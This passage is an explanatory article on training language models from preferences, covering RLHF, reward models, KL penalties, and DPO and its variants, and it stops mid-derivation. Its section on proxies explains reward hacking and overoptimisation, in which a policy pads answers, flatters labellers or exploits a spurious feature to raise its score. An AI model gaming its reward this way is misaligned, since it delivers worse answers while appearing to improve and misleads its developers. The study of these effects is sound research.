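# Training language models without a separate reward model: DPO, imitation and AI feedback

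## What RLHF optimises and how a proxy goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. After pretraining, a model continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions well. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a second network to predict those comparisons, and train the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an early application of this method to language models. OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), made RLHF the usual way to turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

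The weak point of RLHF is the reward model, a second network that misjudges some answers. A language model trained against it is rewarded for finding answers that the reward model overrates. Several methods do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on comparisons between answers. Imitation trains it to copy example answers written by people or by another model. AI feedback still uses comparisons or scores, but a model provides them. Each method keeps some parts of RLHF and drops others, so RLHF is the natural baseline for all of them.

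### The pipeline

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the pretrained model learns to give those answers high probability, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers then freeze one copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and continue training another copy, the policy, $\pi$. For a prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$.

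Next comes the reward model. Labellers see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. To turn these choices into numbers, RLHF borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number for the quality of a response, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. The reward model $r_\phi$ is itself a language model, with its output layer swapped for one that produces a score. Its parameters $\phi$ are set by minimising

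$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the labeller chose, $y_l$ the one that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the dataset. Only differences in reward enter, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The model also leaves no room for cycles, in which people favour A over B, B over C and C over A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that human preferences do contain such cycles.

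The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (typically proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

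Here $D$ is the collection of prompts, and $y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$ means that the responses come from the current policy. This is on-policy training, as opposed to offline training on a fixed dataset. The first term is the average score. The second penalises drift, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes it out as a log-ratio:

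$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it is measured in nats when using natural logarithms. If a policy always gives a response that the reference model gave one time in fifty, its divergence from the reference model is $\log 50$, or about 3.9 nats. The divergence is averaged over the policy's own responses, so the penalty is steep when the policy often gives a response that the reference model hardly ever gave. Swapping the two distributions produces a different number.

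InstructGPT's developers added the penalty at every token to limit overoptimisation of the reward model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives the related reason that the penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of samples the reward model was trained on.

### Proxies, overoptimisation and reward hacking

People want this procedure to produce good answers, but its objective contains the reward model's score, $r_\phi$. The reward model is therefore a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for the intended goal during training. Labels, demonstrations and automatic tests are also proxies.

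A proxy can be wrong without doing harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking of responses is still correct, so no amount of selection on the proxy lowers quality on average. A proxy does harm when its errors favour particular behaviours, because optimisation then produces more of those behaviours.

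Overoptimisation is the stage at which further training still improves the proxy while true quality stalls or falls. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns the policy a high score while defeating the score's purpose, such as padding answers because the reward model scores longer ones higher. The two often occur together, but one can observe a fall in quality without knowing which behaviour caused it.

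Reward hacking also has formal definitions. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, which is an extremely strict condition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition. The proxy must correlate with true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and it is hackable if the policy that is optimal for the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy. In RLHF, the natural base policy is the reference model.

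### A small example

Training a model on a score that predicts quality can still lower quality. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) constructs a case with one prompt and three possible responses, here labelled A, B and C. Quality is the probability that a response is acceptable. The reward is 60% quality and 40% a spurious feature, which was favoured in the preference data but has no bearing on whether a response is acceptable.

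| Response | Probability under reference model | Quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On samples from the reference model, this reward correlates well with quality (about 0.88), because nearly all samples are A or B and the reward ranks those two correctly. But C, the worst response, scores slightly higher than A or B.

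The policy that maximises the RLHF objective gives each response its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Gans works out the two extreme cases, no training and $\beta$ close to zero. The rows in between follow from the same formula.

| $\beta$ | Probability of C | Average reward | Average quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
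| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.620 | 0.861 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| towards 0 | 1.00 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

Average reward rises with each row of the table. Quality also rises at first, because the policy is mostly replacing B with A. Once B is nearly gone, the policy can gain more reward only by replacing A with C, which lowers quality. Below a $\beta$ of roughly 0.008, the trained policy is worse than the reference model, so this reward is hackable by the threshold in *Correlated Proxies*, despite its high correlation with quality.

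Someone watching only the reward would not see quality start to fall. Between $\beta = 0.03$ and the end, the reward rises by 0.02 while quality falls by more than half.

### The rise and fall, measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge every stage of many training runs would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by always marking the one that this "gold" model scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as the proxies. The policies were supervised fine-tuned GPT-3 models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters.

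They optimised against each proxy by PPO and also by best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial policy's gold score set to zero, the curves that fitted were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

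The coefficient $a$ represents the gain from optimisation and $b$ represents how fast that gain erodes. Their values differ by method. Some later accounts get the second formula wrong. Raheja and Pochhi, for example, give a formula quadratic in $d$ for reinforcement learning, whereas the original contains a logarithm.

Because of this difference, the gold score falls more gradually after its peak under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. With best-of-n, the score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning also requires far more KL divergence for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing the two methods.

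Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, a KL of about 6 nats, and it then predicted the result at $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. Larger proxies degraded more slowly under optimisation. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier along the same curve without raising the gold score at any given KL, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

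One limitation of this study is that no human judges anything. The gold and proxy models belong to the same family and may share errors, which would make the proxies look better than they are. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) provides some evidence from people. Human judges compared summaries from policies trained under a range of KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, their preference for the summaries first rose and then fell, and at the weakest penalties the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with what people liked.

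The pattern still appears in current training setups. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) covers reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from rubrics, written criteria for a good answer. On medical questions outside the training distribution, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, leaving the policy worse at step 600 than at step 240, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

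*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis of selection methods by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which the true reward does not always rise and then fall. It can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on where the proxy's errors lie.

### Where the error gets in

Errors can enter RLHF at the label, in the learned score, or through the region into which optimisation pushes the policy.

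The label is wrong when a person's choice does not match what people actually want. Labellers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* agreed with each other only 66.9% of the time on one set of summaries. Random disagreement averages out with enough data, but a shared bias does not. If labellers tend to pick answers that merely look right or that flatter them, even a perfect reward model will reproduce that bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that a trait over-represented among the starting model's high-reward samples becomes more common as optimisation gets stronger. The experiment by Gao and colleagues excludes this source of error because the gold model's labels are correct by construction, so their curves probably understate the problem.

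The learned score can be wrong even when every label is right, because the reward model has to generalise from a finite set of comparisons. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) documents a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. More data helps, but each further gain takes many times more labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 as comparisons increase 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest proxy, a plain logarithm, which also implies slow growth, fits practically as well. They tested best-of-n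 and a reweighting of samples rather than a trained policy.

The region is the least obvious of the three. Suppose that the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Optimisation would then partly select for high noise, but if the noise varied as much as the true reward, each extra point of proxy would still bring half a point of true reward. Gao and colleagues use this argument to show that simple noise cannot explain a falling gold score. They attribute most of the fall to the policy moving outside the range of answers on which the reward model was trained. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model scores length highly, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any that a labeller saw.

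Response C in the example above is a similar case. The reference model produces it one time in fifty, so about 4% of random pairs would contain it, and a reward model could misjudge it badly while still predicting the labels well. The KL penalty addresses this problem by keeping the policy close to the reference model. Collecting fresh comparisons on the policy's new responses and refitting the reward model also addresses it. Gao and colleagues give a rough calculation that splitting the training into $k$ such rounds adds $b\,d \log k$ to the final gold score, assuming the coefficients stay the same from round to round. However, the fresh labels would come from the same sort of labellers, with whatever biases they had before.

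## How DPO turns comparisons into a direct loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The method builds on the formula used earlier to show the effect of $\beta$ on three responses. In that formula, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

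DPO takes the formula that gives the optimal policy for a reward in RLHF and uses it in reverse. Any policy is optimal for some reward, so DPO can calculate that reward from the policy's probabilities, check how well the reward predicts the labellers' choices, and adjust the policy to improve those predictions.

### The derivation

For a single prompt $x$ and a reward $r$, the RLHF objective is to maximise

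$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a quantity to minimise, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define a new distribution, $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

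The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log Z(x)$$

The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The first is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the same distribution, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Take three possible responses, with $\beta = 1$:

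| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × $e^r$ | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.36 | −0.33 |
| $y_2$ | 0.3 | 2 | 2.22 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| $y_3$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.33 |

The fourth column sums to $Z = 3.78$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the optimal probabilities. The last column is the log of the ratio of the optimal probability to the reference probability.

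Computing $Z(x)$ is easy with three responses, but for a language model it is a sum over all possible responses of every length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{235}$ different responses of 50 tokens alone. The sum is impossible to compute exactly, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation, so the closed form is hard to use directly.

DPO gets round this by solving the formula for the reward:

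$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example, $\log Z$ is 1.33, and adding it to the log-ratios gives the original rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Without $Z$, we can still recover the differences between the rewards, but not their absolute values. The log-ratio of $y_2$ is 1 higher than that of $y_1$, which is 1 higher than that of $y_3$, and the rewards differ by the same amounts.

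Differences are all that the Bradley-Terry model uses. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels. With $s(y)$ as shorthand for the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, what remains is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_1) - s(y_2)]\big)$$

Like the rewards, the log-ratios in the table therefore predict that labellers will prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ 73% of the time and to $y_3$ 88% of the time.

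The last step is to put the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and to choose its parameters $\theta$ so that the observed choices become as likely as possible. This gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

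It is the reward-model loss from RLHF with one substitution. In place of the score $r_\phi(x,y)$ stands the implicit reward

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. Rewards that differ only by such an amount predict the same comparisons and have the same optimal policy, and exactly one reward in each such family can be written as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The proof lets $\pi$ be any distribution, but a real network can't represent every distribution, which is one reason why DPO and RLHF can produce different models.

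The cancellation also works for rankings of more than two responses. Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of DPO from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, but practitioners use this version far less than the pairwise one.

### What one update does

The gradient of the loss shows how each comparison changes the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

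Training moves against the gradient. The term for $y_w$ pushes the preferred response up and the term for $y_l$ pushes the rejected response down. Both pushes have the same weight, which is the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong choice. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, both implicit rewards are zero, and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Once the preferred response leads by two points, the weight drops to 0.12. If it trails by two points, the weight is 0.88. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little further effect. (The appendix to the DPO paper swaps the two responses in the weight. The version in the main text is the correct one.)

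The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. On summarisation, the resulting model often repeated a single word over and over. A log-probability can fall without limit, and unlikelihood training keeps lowering it even when the rejected response is already very improbable.

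The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall even as both responses become less likely. A body of research studies this problem.

The size of $\beta$ determines how far the policy must move to express a given preference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default. At that value, a lead of one point in implicit reward corresponds to a difference of 10 nats between the log-ratios, which makes the policy's odds of giving $y_w$ rather than $y_l$ about 22,000 times the reference model's. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a shift of only 0.1 nats on each of 100 tokens is enough to produce this difference.

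### What DPO removes and what it keeps

DPO saves a good deal of computation by removing the separate reward model, the sampling of responses during training and the reinforcement learning algorithm. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SLiC-HF* that PPO needs a reward model and a value network (which estimates the reward to expect), each of which may be about as large as the policy. Developers usually keep both in memory during training, which leaves less room for the policy. Generating responses inside the training loop also makes each step slower.

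A DPO training step needs the log-probabilities of two existing responses under both the policy and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities once, before training. According to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, this halves peak memory use compared with running both models side by side.

DPO still uses human labels, which carry any biases the labellers share. It also keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it can't represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, any better than RLHF can.

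DPO also keeps the reference model. The derivation only requires this model to give every response a nonzero probability, but in practice Rafailov and colleagues use the model that produced the labelled responses whenever it is available. Otherwise, they fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use that as the reference, which brings it closer to the data.

Finally, DPO still has a reward. The log-ratio is a learned score, fitted to the same comparisons with the same kind of loss as a reward model, and it is also a proxy for what people want. Lambert notes that people often misunderstand this point, since the loss seems to train only a policy.

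Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, describe two approximations in RLHF. It replaces pairwise preferences with a score for each response, and it relies on a reward model to generalise from the labelled responses to those that the policy will produce. In their account, DPO keeps the first approximation and bypasses the second. DPO does remove the separate reward model, but the policy itself must still generalise from a finite set of labelled pairs to prompts and responses that nobody labelled.

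### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. The first task was to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and labelled the pairs, so the researchers could measure how much reward each method achieved at each KL divergence. Over 22 training runs with different settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat PPO even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. Since both methods aim at the same objective, that result mostly means PPO did not reach the optimum.

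GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. When the same policies summarised news articles, which neither had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

The third task, dialogue, provides little evidence about how DPO compares with PPO. The only PPO model tested was a publicly available one, and the researchers could not get it to outperform the base model. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO performed as well or better.

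These results showed that a simple classification loss could compete with RLHF with much less effort, but they did not establish that it was better. Lambert cites several later comparisons, some with controlled data, in which reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO.

### Changing the shape of the loss

Researchers have since proposed many variants of DPO. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, show that several of them have one form in common. Let $\rho_\theta$ be the difference between the two log-ratios:

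$$\rho_\theta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta \rho_\theta)\big]$$

Predicting which of two responses a labeller will pick is a classification problem with two classes, and $\beta\rho_\theta$ is the margin by which the prediction is right or wrong. Statisticians have a stock of loss functions $f$ for such problems. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives identity preference optimisation (IPO), and the hinge loss gives sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). They treat the margin differently:

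| Method | $f(z)$ | Loss at $z=-1$ | $z=0$ | $z=1$ | $z=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, while IPO's is lowest at a margin of 1 and rises beyond it, and SLiC's is flat from 1 onwards. Tang and colleagues also list losses from the statistics literature, such as the exponential loss, that yield preference methods nobody had used before.

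**IPO** addresses a problem that arises when labels are unanimous. If labellers prefer one response to another 73% of the time, DPO's loss on that pair is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by one point. If they prefer it every time, no finite difference is large enough, because the logistic function never reaches 100%. The loss is then lowest when the rejected response has zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the intended penalty on drift has no effect. The problem is common because every pair looks unanimous in a dataset with one label per pair.

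RLHF has some protection against this. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that the learned reward model is itself a source of regularisation (anything that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely), which DPO loses. In practice, a reward network gives finite scores, so the KL penalty can balance them.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore changed the objective before deriving a loss from it. Their general objective, ΨPO, is set out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023):

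$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is a fixed policy that supplies rival responses, $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty as $\beta$ does in RLHF, and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. If $\Psi(p)$ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the first term is the average reward minus a constant, and the result is RLHF. Log-odds have no upper limit. On that scale, raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO uses the win rate itself, $\Psi(p) = p$, which cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always counts. (Raheja and Pochhi apply the name ΨPO to the general loss $f(\beta\rho_\theta)$, but that loss comes from Tang and colleagues, and its $f$ is a different function from $\Psi$.)

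The corresponding loss on labelled pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\rho_\theta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

which has the squared form in the table when $\beta = 2\tau$. With $\tau = 0.1$ and unanimous labels, training aims for $\rho_\theta = 5$, where the policy's odds of giving the preferred response are 148 times the reference model's. If 73% of labels favour that response, the target shrinks to 2.3. IPO also does without the Bradley-Terry assumption, an advantage that *Cal-DPO* (2024) notes for SLiC as well.

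*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that, because IPO's target is fixed, a policy can reach zero loss and still favour the rejected response if the reference model strongly favours it. With $\tau = 0.1$, this happens when the reference model assigns the rejected response more than 148 times the probability of the preferred one. IPO also limits only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so the individual probabilities can still move. How well it resists overoptimisation in practice has to be tested experimentally.

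**SLiC** is slightly older than DPO. Zhao and colleagues wanted to avoid PPO's memory use, slow sampling and difficult tuning. Their method, SLiC-HF, uses plain log-probabilities in place of log-ratios:

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{target}} \mid x)$$

The first term widens the gap between the responses until the preferred one leads by $\delta$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is supervised fine-tuning on a target response. It keeps the policy near its starting point without requiring a second copy of the model. The version in the table uses log-ratios instead and leaves out the supervised term.

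Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and compared it with the 6-billion-parameter PPO model from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Human raters preferred the smaller model's summaries 66% of the time, but these were also longer, and at equal length the two models did about equally well. The smaller model's training still needed a separate ranking model, with 11 billion parameters, to choose better and worse responses from the policy's own samples. When they trained the policy directly on the human comparisons instead, its summaries kept getting longer. The checkpoint that the ranking model rated highest from that run beat human-written summaries 83% of the time, as judged by the ranking model itself, against 86% for the version trained with the ranker.

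Tang and colleagues argue that IPO and SLiC restrain the policy more strongly than DPO at the same $\beta$, because their losses stop rewarding a wider margin. But in their experiments, the losses gave similar trade-offs between drift and performance once $\beta$ was tuned for each. Much of the difference between them may therefore come from a different scale for $\beta$.

### Changing the labels or the score

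Other variants change what goes into the loss. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (**KTO**) addresses the need for pairs. A user who clicks a thumbs-up button has rated one answer without comparing it to another, and DPO has no use for that rating. *KTO* (2024) introduced a loss that needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response. In the form given by *MR-Align* (2025), the loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $v$ is the value of a response and $\lambda_y$ is a weight for its label. The value is

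$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_y\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - z\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_y\,\sigma\big(z - \hat r_\theta(x,y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

The baseline $z$ is $\beta$ times an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. It replaces the rival response, so training pushes the implicit reward of desirable responses above $z$ and that of undesirable ones below it. The idea comes from the prospect theory of psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The two kinds of response have separate weights, so the method can also handle a dataset with far more of one than the other.

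DPO gives a pair more weight the more strongly the policy's implicit rewards favor the rejected response. KTO instead gives little weight to a response whose implicit reward is far from the baseline in either direction, because its logistic curve is flat at both ends. This limits the damage from mistaken labels, but the policy also learns little from a correct label that strongly conflicts with its implicit reward. In the KTO paper's experiments, KTO matched or outperformed methods trained on pairs, but the paper concludes that no single loss is best in every setting.

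Simple preference optimisation (**SimPO**) removes the reference model and tries to correct a bias towards long answers. As Raheja and Pochhi set it out, its score is the average log-probability per token, and the preferred response has to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

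where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. In DPO the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so length magnifies it. Raising each token's log-probability by 0.1 nats adds 10 to the log-ratio of a response with 100 tokens and 20 to that of a response with 200. Averaging removes this advantage. It also becomes necessary once the reference model is gone, since the plain log-probability of a long response is almost always lower than that of a short one. In return, SimPO gives up the link to the RLHF objective. Its score is no longer a log-ratio, and no term in the loss measures how far the policy has drifted.

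Odds ratio preference optimisation (**ORPO**) was meant to merge supervised fine-tuning and preference training into a single stage. It adds a preference term to the usual fine-tuning loss on the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Fine-tuning alone makes the preferred response more likely but has no term for the rejected one. ORPO adds that term with an odds ratio, which compares the odds of the two responses. The odds of a response are $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Like SLiC-HF, ORPO relies on supervised training instead of a reference model to keep the policy producing sensible text.

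*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the many DPO variants by whether they change the data, the training process, the constraint on drift, or a property of the resulting model, such as its tendency to write long answers. Lambert thinks the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

### Use in released models

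DPO was not widely adopted at first. Lambert recalls that developers needed some months to find suitable data and settings, in particular a surprisingly low learning rate. Zephyr-β, released in October 2023, was the first of many popular models to use DPO or a close variant. Others include Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, and Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. SLiC-HF came out before DPO but never caught on, which Lambert attributes to a combination of luck and effectiveness.

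In the standard recipe, DPO comes after supervised fine-tuning and replaces both the reward model and the reinforcement learning stage. It can be combined with other training after fine-tuning, and it doesn't have to use a fixed dataset. In online DPO, the current policy generates new pairs of responses during training, and a reward model or an AI judge labels them. This brings back the sampling, and often the separate scorer, that the original method removed.

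The models on Lambert's list date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how developers train the newest systems. Lambert attributes DPO's continued use to its simplicity. Developers can try a new dataset quickly, and better data can make up for a slightly weaker algorithm. But he expects reasoning models, which developers train mainly with reinforcement learning, to draw investment back to reinforcement learning for preferences as well. A developer that already maintains the infrastructure for large-scale reinforcement learning saves less by using DPO instead.

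## When DPO and RLHF give different models

DPO and RLHF are both meant to find the policy that maximizes $r^*$, the true reward behind the labellers' choices, minus a KL penalty. Both methods find it if the network can represent any distribution over responses, the labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and there are enough comparisons, covering all the responses, to determine the difference in reward between any two.

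Under these conditions, a sufficiently flexible reward model recovers $r^*$ up to a constant for each prompt, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for it. DPO's implicit reward also matches $r^*$ up to a constant for each prompt, so DPO reaches the same policy. Real training meets none of the three conditions exactly.

### A policy that cannot represent every distribution

A language model has billions of parameters, but there are vastly more possible prompts and responses, so training can't set each probability independently. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that the implicit rewards a network can express in DPO form a lower-dimensional surface in the space of all possible rewards, and that $r^*$ usually lies off that surface, which statisticians call misspecification.

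DPO then picks the expressible reward $r$ that minimises

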